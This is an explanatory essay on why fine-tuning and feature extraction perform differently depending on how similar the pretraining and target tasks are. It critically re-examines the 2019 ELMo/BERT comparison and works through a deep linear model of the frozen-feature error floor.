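# Why fine-tuning and feature extraction can differ when pretraining and target tasks are similar or dissimilar

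## The two methods and what "similar tasks" can mean

Transfer learning means training a neural network on one task and then reusing it for another. The first stage, pretraining, usually uses a very large dataset, such as millions of photographs or a large body of text. The later task, called the target task, often has much less data. Two common ways to adapt the network are fine-tuning, which continues to train the whole network on the target task, and feature extraction, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged and trains only a new output part on top of it. In *To Tune or Not to Tune?*, Peters, Ruder and Smith (2019) compared the two methods on the language models ELMo and BERT and concluded that the better method depends on how similar the pretraining and target tasks are. Later researchers mostly accept that similarity matters but disagree about which method it favours.

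Suppose a network has learned to sort photographs into a thousand everyday categories, and a birdwatching club with 3,000 labelled photographs wants to use it to identify ten species of garden bird. Successive layers of the network turn each photograph into a list of, say, 2,000 numbers, and a last layer turns those numbers into scores for the thousand categories. The layers that produce the 2,000 numbers are called the backbone, and the numbers are called the pretrained features, or the representation. The club replaces the last layer with a new one, called the head, which has an output for each of the ten species. If the head is a single linear layer, the score for each species is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so the head has 20,010 parameters to learn, while the backbone may have tens of millions.

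A backbone with weights B turns a photograph x into features g_B(x), and a head with weights v turns the features into a prediction. Pretraining supplies the starting backbone weights, B₀. Feature extraction holds B at B₀ and adjusts only v. Linear probing is feature extraction with a single linear layer as the head, but the head can be larger. In *How to prepare your task head for finetuning*, Ren, Bae and colleagues (2023) allow the head to include the top layers of the original network, reset to random weights, so where the backbone ends is partly a matter of choice. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) define fine-tuning as adjusting v and B together by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the training error. B starts from B₀, and v usually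 starts from random values.

### Why a difference needs explaining

On the training data, fine-tuning ought never to lose. Whatever solution the club can reach with a frozen backbone is also open to fine-tuning, which need only leave the backbone weights at B₀ and arrive at the same head. If L(v, B) is the error on the training photographs, then

min over v and B of L(v, B) ≤ min over v of L(v, B₀),

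because the right-hand side searches a subset of what the left-hand side searches. The inequality can be strict. Kumar and colleagues prove, for a network of two linear layers, that if no linear combination of the pretrained features gives the target function, then under mild conditions fine-tuning removes an error that linear probing cannot. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) puts the relation in terms of capacity: both methods are ways of reading information out of a representation, and fine-tuning is the reader with more capacity.

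The argument assumes that both methods use the same head. Researchers often give frozen features a larger head than they give a fine-tuned network, as Peters and colleagues did, and then neither set of solutions contains the other. The argument also concerns the best possible fit, which a particular training run may not reach. Linear probing with the usual error measures is a convex problem, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Fine-tuning has no such guarantee, and a badly configured run can end with a higher training error than a linear probe.

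With equal heads and competent training, fine-tuning should still fit the 3,000 photographs at least as well as feature extraction. If it does worse on test photographs, the cause must be the limited data, the path that training took, or a test set that differs from the training set.

Limited data is the most familiar of these. If one member of the club took all the robin pictures with the same camera, a network with millions of adjustable weights can learn to recognize the camera instead of the bird. A linear head on frozen features can make the same mistake, but in fewer ways. With unlimited photographs of the same kind, training error and test error would be equal, so the problem would disappear and the inequality above would hold for both.

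The path matters because, when weights far outnumber examples, many settings of the weights fit the training photographs perfectly but give different predictions on other photographs. These settings all have the same training error, so which one training reaches depends on where it starts and how it proceeds. Kumar and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same error and differ only in their starting weights, yet perform very differently on test data. So even when the frozen solution is available to fine-tuning, gradient descent may end up somewhere else.

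The test set may also differ from the training data, as it would if the club tried its network on pencil sketches. However many garden photographs the club collects, they don't determine how the network should handle a sketch, so two networks that agree on every photograph can differ on sketches. Feature distortion is a proposed explanation for why fine-tuning can lower accuracy on such inputs. On this account, fine-tuning changes the features of some inputs but not others, so one head no longer works for both.

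### Similar in what respect

Researchers use "similar tasks" in at least three senses, and a pair of tasks can be close in one and far apart in another.

One way tasks can be similar is in their inputs. *A Comprehensive Survey on Transfer Learning* (2019) distinguishes a domain, which is a space of possible inputs and a probability distribution over them, from a task, which is a set of labels and the function that assigns them. Photographs of garden birds are close in domain to everyday photographs, even though the labels are new. For text, we can roughly compare domains by how often each word occurs in the pretraining and target collections.

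Another sense concerns the training objective, meaning what the network had to predict during pretraining. Two backbones might see the same photographs, but one learns to name the main object and the other learns to fill in missing patches. Naming birds is much closer to naming objects than to filling in patches. Peters and colleagues rely mainly on this sense of similarity. BERT's pretraining included judging whether one sentence follows another, which resembles target tasks that compare two sentences.

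The remaining sense is feature overlap, meaning how much of the function that the target task requires can be reproduced by a combination of the pretrained features. In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) calculate this overlap exactly for a simple case. Each input x is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The correct answer is a weighted sum of these numbers, β_s·x in pretraining and β_t·x in the target task. Both weight vectors have length one, and the angle between them is θ. They show that a deep linear network (one whose layers only take weighted sums) ends up with a single useful feature, β_s·x, if it starts pretraining from very small weights. A linear head can only rescale that feature, and the best rescaling captures a share cos²θ of the variance in the target answers. That share is a quarter at 60 degrees and zero at 90 degrees.

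The inputs in this model have the same distribution at every angle, and both tasks are regressions with squared error. At 90 degrees, the tasks therefore have the same input distribution and form of objective but no feature overlap. Tahir and colleagues also prove that several standard distances between datasets need not correspond to how much pretraining helps.

For a more familiar pair, suppose the pretraining task is to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and the target task is to tell digits below five from the rest. The images are the same and both tasks are two-way classifications. But if the pretrained features record only whether a digit is odd or even, a head on those features can do little, because knowing that a digit is even raises the chance that it is below five from 50% to only 60%. A backbone that had learned to recognize all ten digits would work well for both tasks.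 Feature overlap therefore depends on what a particular network has learned, and cannot be determined from the two datasets alone. Very different images can also share useful features. A sketch of a robin has very little in common with a photograph of one, pixel by pixel, but features that respond to the shape of a beak may work for both.

*Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (Lee, Goldt and Saxe, 2021) makes a finer distinction between the features that two tasks need and the readout, the weights that combine features into an answer. Two tasks may need the same features but combine them in conflicting ways, which a single similarity score would hide. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and Mitigating the Impact of Task Similarity for Continual Learning*, finds that in a linear model, having similar features but dissimilar readouts is especially damaging both to learning the new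 task and to keeping the old one.

### What counts as doing better

Suppose the club has fine-tuned its network and wants to know whether that was wise. It can test the network on new photographs from the same gardens, which measures in-distribution accuracy. It can test it on sketches of the same ten species, or on photographs of them from another country, which measures out-of-distribution accuracy. It can also test how well the network still sorts images into the thousand everyday categories, which measures retention.

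Out-of-distribution accuracy depends on the gap between the target task's training and test data, whereas "similar tasks" usually refers to the gap between pretraining and the target task. The two gaps are easy to confuse. Fine-tuning could do poorly when the test data differ greatly from the training data without doing poorly on tasks unlike pretraining, or the reverse.

Feature extraction retains the old task perfectly because the backbone doesn't change. If the club puts the old head back, it gets exactly the old predictions. Fine-tuning changes the backbone, so the old head may no longer suit it. Lee and colleagues measure this by keeping a separate head for each task. They define forgetting as the rise in error on the old task from the moment of the switch to the new task until some later time, and transfer as the fall in error on the new task over the same period.

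Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of ability on earlier tasks caused by training on a new one. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, cite work on neural networks from between 1989 and 1999 for this definition. They caution that a network that performs worse on an old task has not necessarily lost the knowledge behind it. In a language model, a different prompt or brief retraining on a few old examples can sometimes restore the ability. For the club's network, a poor retention score with the old head might mean that the useful features are gone, or that the network now encodes them differently and the head needs refitting.

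Apparent disagreements about the two methods often come from mixing these scores. For example, one fine-tuning run could improve accuracy on garden photographs, reduce it on sketches, and ruin the model's ability to sort images into a thousand categories. Three researchers who each reported one of these results would all be right, even though they would seem to contradict one another.

### Measuring change in the features

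Several explanations for the difference between the methods depend on how much fine-tuning changes the features. Representation drift is the measured change in a network's features between the start and end of fine-tuning, and it is zero under feature extraction.

The simplest measure is Euclidean distance, ‖g_B(x) − g_B₀(x)‖, the straight-line distance between a photograph's features after fine-tuning and before, averaged over photographs. Kumar and colleagues use it, and conveniently, one can compute it separately for different groups of inputs, such as photographs and sketches. Ren and colleagues add the cosine of the angle between the old and new features, because a feature vector can grow longer without changing direction.

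Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares relations between examples instead of positions. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks, and *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) notes that it applies equally to one network with two different sets of weights. Let X be a table of the old features, with one row per photograph and one column per feature, and Y the same table after fine-tuning. One first subtracts the average from every column. The linear version is then

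CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This is the same as listing how similar each pair of photographs is under the old features, doing so again under the new ones, and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists. The result runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect match. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) ranks CKA among the most widely used measures of its kind.

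The two measures can disagree about which of two changes is larger. For example, four photographs might have just two features each, at the points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Rotating the features by a quarter turn moves every point by about 1.41, but CKA stays at 1 because it ignores rotation and uniform rescaling. Stretching the first feature by a factor of three moves the points by only 1 on average, but CKA falls to 0.78. The old linear head would give wrong scores after either change, but a newly fitted one could undo either completely, so a large drift on either measure is not by itself evidence of harm.

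CKA scores can change when features are stretched, even though a new head can undo the stretch. Kornblith and colleagues defend this sensitivity by arguing that gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which features vary most, so stretching them changes how later training goes. They also prove that if no reversible linear change can affect a measure, it gives the same score to all full-rank representations when there are at least as many features as examples. With 2,000 features, the club would need more than 2,000 photographs for such a measure to be informative.

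Theorists describe the same contrast as one between lazy and rich training. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defined lazy training, in which the network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights, so the error falls while the features barely change. In rich training, also called feature learning, the features change substantially and become specific to the task. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) applies both terms to pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can fall into either regime, and *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links the outcome to the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, with small steps tending to keep the network close to its pretrained features and large steps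 tending to change them.

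## The 2019 finding that similarity decides which method wins

In early 2019, the two leading pretrained language models, ELMo and BERT, were used in opposite ways. ELMo's designers froze it and trained a sizeable new network on its features, while BERT's designers fine-tuned the whole model and added only a thin output layer. When Peters and colleagues tried both methods on both models across seven datasets, fine-tuning helped BERT on some tasks where it hurt ELMo.

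### The models and the datasets

ELMo consists of two language models, one that predicts each word from the words before it and one from the words after it. Each is a two-layer LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read. Peters, Neumann and colleagues trained both on about 30 million sentences (*Deep contextualized word representations*, 2018). BERT is a Transformer, in which every layer can relate each word directly to every other word. Devlin, Chang and colleagues trained it on 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia to fill in words hidden at random and to judge whether one passage really followed another (*BERT*, 2018). The 2019 comparison used BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 110 million parameters.

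Two of the seven datasets contain single sentences. The task in CoNLL 2003 is to mark the names of people, places, organisations and other entities in newswire, and in SST-2 it is to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The other five contain pairs of sentences. The task in MNLI and SICK-E is to classify whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "A man is playing a guitar" implies "A man is playing an instrument". In MRPC the task is to identify whether two sentences from online news mean the same thing, and in STS-B and SICK-R it is to predict how similar people judged two sentences to be, on a scale up to 5.

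The datasets differ greatly in size. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) lists 393,000 training examples for MNLI and 67,000 for SST-2, but only 7,000 for STS-B and 3,700 for MRPC.

### How the two set-ups differed

For feature extraction, Peters and colleagues gave each task a substantial head, which read all the layers of the backbone at once. If h_j is the feature vector for a word at layer j, the head's input is

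γ · (s₀h₀ + s₁h₁ + … + s_L h_L),

where the weights s_j are positive and add up to one, and γ rescales the total. Training on the target task sets γ and the weights, so each task can draw on whichever layers suit it.

For sentence pairs, the head was a network called ESIM. It runs an LSTM over each sentence in both directions, then uses attention, a kind of weighted lookup, to match each word with the most relevant words in the other sentence. Another LSTM processes the matches before the output layer. Entity recognition used a two-layer LSTM as its head, and sentiment used a similarly complex network with attention.

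The fine-tuned models had much simpler heads. BERT had one output layer on its final features. For sentiment, ELMo had an output layer on pooled features, the largest value each feature takes in the sentence. For entity recognition, it had a CRF, an output layer that scores whole sequences of labels instead of one label at a time. ELMo reads each sentence separately, so for sentence pairs the researchers added an attention step with no trainable weights of its own to combine them.

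In their own runs, they searched over learning rates, dropout, weight decay and length of training for both methods. They chose the best settings on development sets, which are labelled examples held back for that purpose, and then evaluated those settings on the test sets.

### Results

The differences below are fine-tuning minus feature extraction, so a positive number favours fine-tuning.

| Dataset | Task | ELMo frozen | ELMo fine-tuned | Difference | BERT frozen | BERT fine-tuned | Difference |
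|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 | entity names | 91.7 | 91.9 | +0.2 | 92.2 | 92.4 | +0.2 |
| SST-2 | sentiment | 91.8 | 91.2 | −0.6 | 93.0 | 93.5 | +0.5 |
| MNLI | inference | 79.6 | 76.4 | −3.2 | 84.6 | 84.6 | 0.0 |
| SICK-E | inference | 86.3 | 83.3 | −3.3 | 84.8 | 85.8 | +1.0 |
| SICK-R | similarity | 86.1 | 83.3 | −2.8 | 86.4 | 88.7 | +2.3 |
| MRPC | paraphrase | 76.0 | 74.7 | −1.3 | 78.1 | 84.8 | +6.7 |
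| STS-B | similarity | 75.9 | 75.5 | −0.4 | 82.9 | 87.1 | +4.2 |

Most of these scores are percentages of correct answers. The scores for SICK-R and STS-B are correlations with the human ratings, multiplied by 100. CoNLL 2003 uses F1, which combines the share of names the model marks that are correct with the share of real names it finds. The published difference for ELMo on SICK-E is −3.3, although the two published scores differ by 3.0.

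On named entity recognition and sentiment analysis, the two methods scored within 0.6 points of each other for both models. The large gaps were all on sentence-pair tasks. Compared with feature extraction, fine-tuning lowered ELMo's scores by about three points on MNLI, SICK-E and SICK-R, but raised BERT's by 2.3 to 6.7 points on SICK-R, MRPC and STS-B.

Some of the smaller gaps may be noise. MRPC has about 1,700 test pairs, so ELMo's 1.3-point loss is about 22 pairs, and a different test sample could easily have erased it. BERT's 6.7-point gain is about 114 pairs, too many to explain as noise.

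### The similarity reading

Peters and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning works well when the pretraining and target tasks are very similar and poorly when they are very different. BERT's pretraining included judging whether one passage follows another, which they considered close to the similarity and paraphrase tasks. ELMo was pretrained only to predict words, so they considered all the sentence-pair tasks distant from its pretraining.

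As evidence, they pointed to Skip-thoughts, an older model that learned by predicting neighbouring sentences. It trailed frozen ELMo by 10 points on sentiment and by nearly 17 on MNLI. But it scored 86.6 against ELMo's 86.1 on SICK-R, and 75.8 against 76.0 on MRPC. Its pretraining probably suited these last two tasks, since it roughly matched ELMo on them despite being much weaker elsewhere.

However, the Skip-thoughts scores come from frozen features, so they are evidence only that well-matched pretraining helps feature extraction. The claim about BERT is that a good match helps fine-tuning more than it helps feature extraction. One could just as well expect the reverse, since features that already suit the task leave less for fine-tuning to improve. Explaining the BERT results by similarity therefore requires a further mechanism, which the study doesn't provide.

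### Tests of how the models compare sentences

The researchers recognized that architecture might explain the results instead. An LSTM that reads one word at a time may be bad at comparing two sentences, whatever its pretraining task. To test this, they fine-tuned ELMo with and without the attention step between the sentences. Without it, the development score fell from 80.2 to 38.5 on STS-B and from 84.0 to 51.8 on SICK-R. The drops on SICK-E (83.8 to 70.9) and MRPC (77.0 to 72.3) were smaller, but far larger than any difference between fine-tuning and feature extraction for ELMo.

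This test supports an explanation unrelated to similarity. The fine-tuned ELMo combines the two sentences only after the last LSTM layer, and the only trainable part after that point is the output layer. ESIM, the head on the frozen ELMo, has a whole trainable LSTM after the sentences are combined. BERT takes both sentences in together, so all 12 layers can compare them, and fine-tuning can adjust how they do it. ELMo may have done worse with fine-tuning on sentence pairs because the set-up left it little room to learn how to compare them.

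The researchers froze BERT and compared encoding both sentences together with encoding them separately. Separate encoding lowered the development score by 4.3 points on SICK-E, 1.9 on MRPC and 1.3 on STS-B, but raised it by 0.4 on SICK-R. They took the drops as evidence that BERT's features encode relations between sentences and so suit these tasks particularly well. But the benefit of joint encoding doesn't match the gains from fine-tuning. Joint encoding helped most on SICK-E, where fine-tuning gained only one point, and didn't help on SICK-R, where fine-tuning gained 2.3.

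### Tests of the head and the training schedule

Peters and colleagues tested ELMo on entity recognition with the same heads under both methods. Frozen ELMo reached an F1 of 91.9 on the development set with only a CRF, and 95.5 with an LSTM added below the CRF. Fine-tuned ELMo with only a CRF reached 95.1, or 95.5 with gradual unfreezing, a schedule that trains the top layer first and unfreezes one more layer on each pass through the data. Adding an LSTM to the fine-tuned model, with the same schedule, lowered the score to 95.2.

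So the better method on this task depends on the head. Fine-tuning wins by more than three points with a CRF alone, but loses by 0.3 with an LSTM and a CRF. The two methods nearly tie in the main results because each uses the head that suits it. This is a sensible way to compare two finished systems, but it gives little evidence about the effect of changing the backbone's weights.

Peters and colleagues considered whether fine-tuned models did worse on distant tasks because they had too few parameters. They rejected this explanation because fine-tuning also trains the backbone, and so optimises more parameters than feature extraction does. That is true, but it doesn't rule out the explanation for sentence-pair tasks, because almost all of the trainable parameters in fine-tuned ELMo process each sentence separately, before the model combines the two.

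ELMo was also difficult to fine-tune at first. The best runs used a learning rate that rose and then fell, and that was multiplied by 0.4 at each layer down from the top. BERT worked with its default schedule. Imperfect training could therefore still explain part of ELMo's drop in performance with fine-tuning, and later work on the instability of fine-tuning makes this more plausible.

### A test of similarity in vocabulary

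MNLI draws its sentences from several genres, which allowed the researchers to vary the domain while holding the task fixed. They adapted BERT to five genres separately and measured how far each genre's vocabulary was from BERT's pretraining text. The measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P(w) and Q(w) are the frequencies of word w in two collections, and M(w) is the average of the two, it is

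½ Σ P(w) log[P(w)/M(w)] + ½ Σ Q(w) log[Q(w)/M(w)],

summed over all words. It is zero when the frequencies are identical and grows as they diverge.

| Genre | Divergence from pretraining text | Fine-tuning minus feature extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone conversations | 0.21 | −1.1 |
| Government documents | 0.18 | −0.2 |
| Travel | 0.14 | −0.6 |
| Fiction | 0.09 | +0.4 |
| *Slate* magazine | 0.09 | −0.6 |

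Peters and colleagues found no significant correlation and concluded that the distance between domains has no major effect, at least on this task. The evidence for that is weak, because with only five genres a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in size to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have detected only a very strong relationship. The correlation they found is about −0.59, which is not small and is in the direction their main reading would predict, with fine-tuning doing worse on more distant text. The test also concerns similarity of inputs, while their main claim concerns similarity of training objectives, so neither result would have been much evidence for or against that claim.

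The same figures show feature extraction doing slightly better than fine-tuning in four of the five genres. This is a little surprising, because the researchers recommend fine-tuning for BERT on sentence-pair tasks like this one.

### What fine-tuning does to the layers

The researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer of BERT, using that layer's features averaged over all the words in the input, to see where BERT holds the information each task needs. They did this before and after fine-tuning on SST-2, MRPC, STS-B and CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Fine-tuning improved the classifiers at every layer. Before fine-tuning, scores on the single-sentence tasks rose gradually towards the top layers, while scores on the sentence-pair tasks levelled off after the fourth layer. Peters and colleagues suggest that the upper layers of pretrained BERT add little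 for sentence pairs, which could be why fine-tuning is particularly useful for those tasks.

The suggestion is reasonable, but the improvement at every layer is weak support for it. Fine-tuning had already trained the features on the same task's labels, so we would expect them to become easier to classify. They also became easier to classify on SST-2, where fine-tuning beat a frozen backbone with a large head by only half a point. A linear classifier measures how directly a layer encodes the answer, and a large head can often recover an answer that is encoded less directly.

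They also estimated the mutual information between features and labels, which is the number of bits by which knowing the features reduces uncertainty about the label. The estimate for pretrained features was close to zero on every task and layer, except for a small value at the last layer on SST-2. The estimate for fine-tuned features was much higher, rising gradually through the middle and upper layers on MRPC and sharply in the last layers on the single-sentence tasks.

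An estimate of zero mutual information is hard to reconcile with the linear classifiers on the same averaged features, whose scores rose from layer to layer before any fine-tuning. If the mutual information were really zero, no classifier of any size could beat guessing. The estimator gave zero for random labels, so it doesn't seem to detect information that isn't there. It probably misses information in the features that is hard to detect. If so, the pretrained features already contained the answer, and the estimate rose after fine-tuning because the answer became more prominent.

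### What the design can support

The study's practical advice is narrower than its headline. For sentence-pair tasks, Peters and colleagues recommend feature extraction with ELMo and fine-tuning with BERT. In other cases, they recommend either method. Their results mostly support this advice for those two models, but several features of the study's design make it hard to explain the pattern by task similarity.

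With only two models, any difference between them could be the cause. BERT has more layers than ELMo, a different architecture, different training text and a different objective. Isolating the effect of the objective would require training two copies of one architecture on the same text, one with the task of judging whether one passage follows another and one without it.

The researchers also decided which tasks counted as close after seeing the scores, and an independent judge might have sorted them differently. Before the comparison existed, Devlin and colleagues described MRPC as "substantially different from the pre-training tasks". On their classification, BERT's largest gain from fine-tuning was therefore on a distant task. They also say they added the passage-order task with question answering and inference in mind. That would make inference tasks close, yet BERT showed no gap between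 the two methods on MNLI and a gap of only one point on SICK-E.

The amount of training data could account for part of this. ESIM starts from random weights, so it may train well on frozen BERT features with MNLI's 393,000 examples but not with MRPC's 3,700. Fine-tuning BERT adds far fewer new weights, so it should suffer less from a small dataset. This would explain why BERT's advantage from fine-tuning is large on MRPC and STS-B and absent on MNLI. It would not explain why fine-tuning ELMo lost 3.2 points on MNLI, where data is plentiful.

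Peters and colleagues fine-tuned BERT themselves on only the two SICK datasets and took the other five fine-tuned scores from Devlin and colleagues, so the two largest gaps in the study compare one team's frozen model with another team's fine-tuned one. The MRPC gap also looks less reliable because it is only 3.4 points on the development set, about half the gap on the test set. Frozen BERT scored 83.3 there, and Devlin and colleagues report an average of 86.7 for fine-tuned BERT-base over five runs on the development set.

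Devlin and colleagues had earlier compared the two methods on entity recognition, using a two-layer LSTM on the frozen features. Fine-tuning scored 96.4 on the development set and the best frozen version scored 96.1, which agrees with the near-tie in the 2019 study. The frozen score depended on which layers the LSTM took as input. It was 94.9 with the last layer alone, 95.5 with a weighted sum of all 12, and 96.1 with the last four concatenated. On this task, the choice of layers made a larger difference (1.2 points) than the choice between fine-tuning and the best frozen version (0.3 points).

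### From a finding to a rule, and a puzzle

The finding soon became general advice. In *The State of Transfer Learning in NLP*, a guide based on a 2019 tutorial, Ruder wrote that feature extraction seems preferable when the source and target tasks are dissimilar, and that the two methods often perform about equally otherwise. He added that the outcome depends on how much effort goes into tuning, since fine-tuning may need a longer search for good settings.

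Practitioners moved towards fine-tuning anyway, partly for convenience. *Pre-trained Models for Natural Language Processing* (2020) favours it as more general because feature extraction needs a more complex architecture for each task. *Introduction to Neural Transfer Learning with Transformers for Social Science Text Analysis* (2021) described fine-tuning as the standard procedure.

Peters and colleagues believed that computer vision research supported their finding. They cited work in which fine-tuning did well when networks moved from one image classification task to another, and other work suggesting that it was less useful for distant tasks such as labelling every pixel of an image. But a common rule of thumb in the field is to do the opposite, freezing the backbone when the new task resembles the old one, because its features already fit, and fine-tuning when the new task is distant,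 because they don't.

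## Explanation one: frozen features may lack what the target task needs

The rationale for the rule of thumb is that a frozen backbone has an error floor, which is higher when the pretrained features overlap less with the target task. Suppose two of the club's ten species look alike except for the colour of their legs, and the pretrained features don't encode leg colour. No head can then tell the two apart, however many photographs the club collects. Fine-tuning can remove the floor by changing the backbone until its features encode leg colour, but this may take many more photographs.

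The clearest case for this view is the deep linear model of Tahir and colleagues. The correct answer is β_s·x in pretraining and β_t·x in the target task, and θ is the angle between the two weight vectors. The model is simple enough that test error can be calculated exactly for a frozen backbone, fine-tuning and training from scratch.

### Why pretraining discards features

In the two-layer case, a matrix W₁ turns the input into hidden features, and a column of weights W₂ combines those features into one output. Gradient descent with very small steps leaves the difference W₁ᵀW₁ − W₂W₂ᵀ unchanged. If all the weights start near zero, the difference stays near zero, so the two terms remain almost equal. Because W₂ is a single column, W₂W₂ᵀ has rank one, and W₁ must then have rank one too. This means every hidden unit computes a multiple of the same weighted sum of the inputs. Since the network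 has learned the pretraining task, that sum is β_s·x. In deeper networks, the same argument applies from each layer to the one before it.

Image classifiers show a milder version of this, called neural collapse, in which the features of all the images in a class draw together around one point late in training. *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) compares features from two depths of a network pretrained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more collapsed features did slightly better on the original classes (12.6% error against 15.5%) but much worse on eight other datasets (66% average error against 42%). Because the two sets of features also differ in depth, collapse may not be the only cause.

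### The error floor

To find the floor in the linear model, split the target vector into a part along β_s and a part along a perpendicular direction ν of length one:

β_t = cosθ · β_s + sinθ · ν.

A linear head on the single feature can only choose a multiplier b, so the test error is

‖bβ_s − β_t‖² = (b − cosθ)² + sin²θ.

The best multiplier is cosθ, which leaves an error of sin²θ. The head also has to estimate b from n noisy examples. The part of the answer along ν acts as extra noise in that estimate, so if the labels have noise of variance σ², the total noise variance is σ² + sin²θ. Averaged over random training sets, this gives

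frozen error = sin²θ + (σ² + sin²θ)/(n − 2).

The last term shrinks as the number of examples grows, but sin²θ doesn't. A network that always output zero would have an error of 1, so the error that more examples can't remove is a quarter of the variance in the correct answers when θ is 30 degrees and three quarters when θ is 60 degrees.

The head isn't overfitting, so penalizing large head weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, can't help and instead increases the error. Tahir and colleagues prove that with many examples and a penalty of strength λ, the error becomes 1 − cos²θ · (1 + 2λ)/(1 + λ)², which always increases with λ. When θ is 30 degrees, a penalty of 0.5 raises the error from 0.25 to 0.33.

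### What fine-tuning does instead

Let d be the number of input dimensions and γ = n/d. When there are fewer examples than dimensions, the examples span only a fraction γ of the possible directions. A network that trains from scratch with very small starting weights fits the answers in those directions and stays at zero in the others. Its test error is

(1 − γ) + γσ²/(1 − γ) if γ < 1, and σ²/(γ − 1) if γ > 1.

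Fine-tuning also changes the network's answer only in the directions that the examples span, but in the other directions it keeps the pretrained answer β_s instead of zero. The fine-tuning theorem of Tahir and colleagues is

fine-tuned error = scratch error + (1 − γ)(1 − 2cosθ) if γ ≤ 1,

fine-tuned error = scratch error if γ > 1.

The added term reflects the choice between two guesses for the unseen directions. Guessing zero gives a squared error of ‖β_t‖², which is 1, and guessing β_s gives ‖β_t − β_s‖², which is 2 − 2cosθ. The pretrained guess is better when the angle is below 60 degrees and worse above that. With more examples than dimensions, the data determine a single best answer, so the starting weights no longer matter.

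The following errors are for 500 input dimensions and σ = 0.2, which Tahir and colleagues also used in simulations to check their formulas.

| Examples | Angle | Frozen backbone | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 60° | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 60° | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With 1,000 examples, fine-tuning lowers the error by 0.21 at 30 degrees and by 0.71 at 60 degrees, so it helps more when the tasks are less similar, as the rule of thumb implies. With 100 examples, fine-tuning lowers the error by 0.03 at 30 degrees but raises it by 0.05 at 60 degrees. So even in this simple model, the effect of similarity depends on how much target data there is.

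With 100 examples, fine-tuning has the lower error between about 13 and 53 degrees and the frozen backbone does outside that range, so the relation isn't always a steady rise or fall, either. When the tasks are nearly identical, the frozen features suffice, and a head that learns one number picks up less noise than a whole network does. When the tasks are very different, fine-tuning leaves a wrong answer in place in the 400 directions that the examples don't cover.

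### When pretraining is worse than starting over

Tahir and colleagues show how the angle and the amount of target data determine whether each method beats training from scratch. For fine-tuning with fewer target examples than dimensions, pretraining helps when the angle is below 60 degrees and hurts when it is above. With more examples than dimensions, pretraining makes no difference to fine-tuning.

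Without label noise, a frozen pretrained backbone does worse than training from scratch once γ exceeds cos²θ, that is, once the target data cover a larger share of the answer than the pretrained feature does. Label noise changes where this happens. With σ = 0.2 and 500 dimensions, frozen features at θ = 30 degrees do better than training from scratch up to about 580 examples. At 60 degrees, they do better up to about 130 examples, worse between about 130 and 470, better again between about 470 and 530, and worse above that.

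The brief recovery around 500 examples is an artefact of training from scratch without regularisation. When the numbers of examples and dimensions are nearly equal, the network can only just fit the noisy labels, and its test error rises sharply. The fine-tuning formula has the same spike. In simulations of training from scratch, a well-chosen penalty on large weights removed the spike.

### Why distances between datasets can mislead

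A measure of how different two datasets are may not predict the floor well if the floor depends on features. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as one distribution makes data from the other less probable. In the linear model it equals (1 − cosθ)/σ². With σ = 0.2, it rises from 0 when the tasks are identical to 25 at 90 degrees and 50 at 180 degrees, where every target answer is the negative of the pretraining answer. The floor rises from 0 to 1 at 90 degrees, but it falls back to 0 at 180 degrees, where the divergence is greatest, because a head can reverse the sign of a feature.

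Tahir and colleagues prove this in general. For any function built from a set of features, they construct another from the same features that diverges from it by as much as one likes. One way is to multiply the original function by a large negative number. A new head can undo that multiplication exactly, so if pretraining has learned the features, transfer succeeds at any distance. The argument also works for the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one must move data to turn one dataset into the other. The theorem is also stated for the Dudley metric, but it can't hold there as stated because that metric never exceeds 2.

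A useful correlation could still exist in practice, since real pairs of tasks are seldom rescaled copies of each other. But the proof means that a weak link between vocabulary and the benefit of fine-tuning, like the one Peters and colleagues reported, is not evidence against the missing-features explanation.

### How depth and data change the relevant similarity

Even in linear models, which kind of similarity matters depends on the network. Shachaf, Brutzkus and Globerson (2021), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Fine-tuning with Linear Teachers*, allow the source and target vectors to differ in length as well as direction. With a single layer, the error after fine-tuning depends on the difference β_t − β_s in the directions the examples don't span. If the target vector is three times the source vector, fine-tuning leaves the pretrained weights too small in those directions. With 100 examples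 in 500 equally varied dimensions and no noise, the remaining error is then about 36% of the variance in the target answers.

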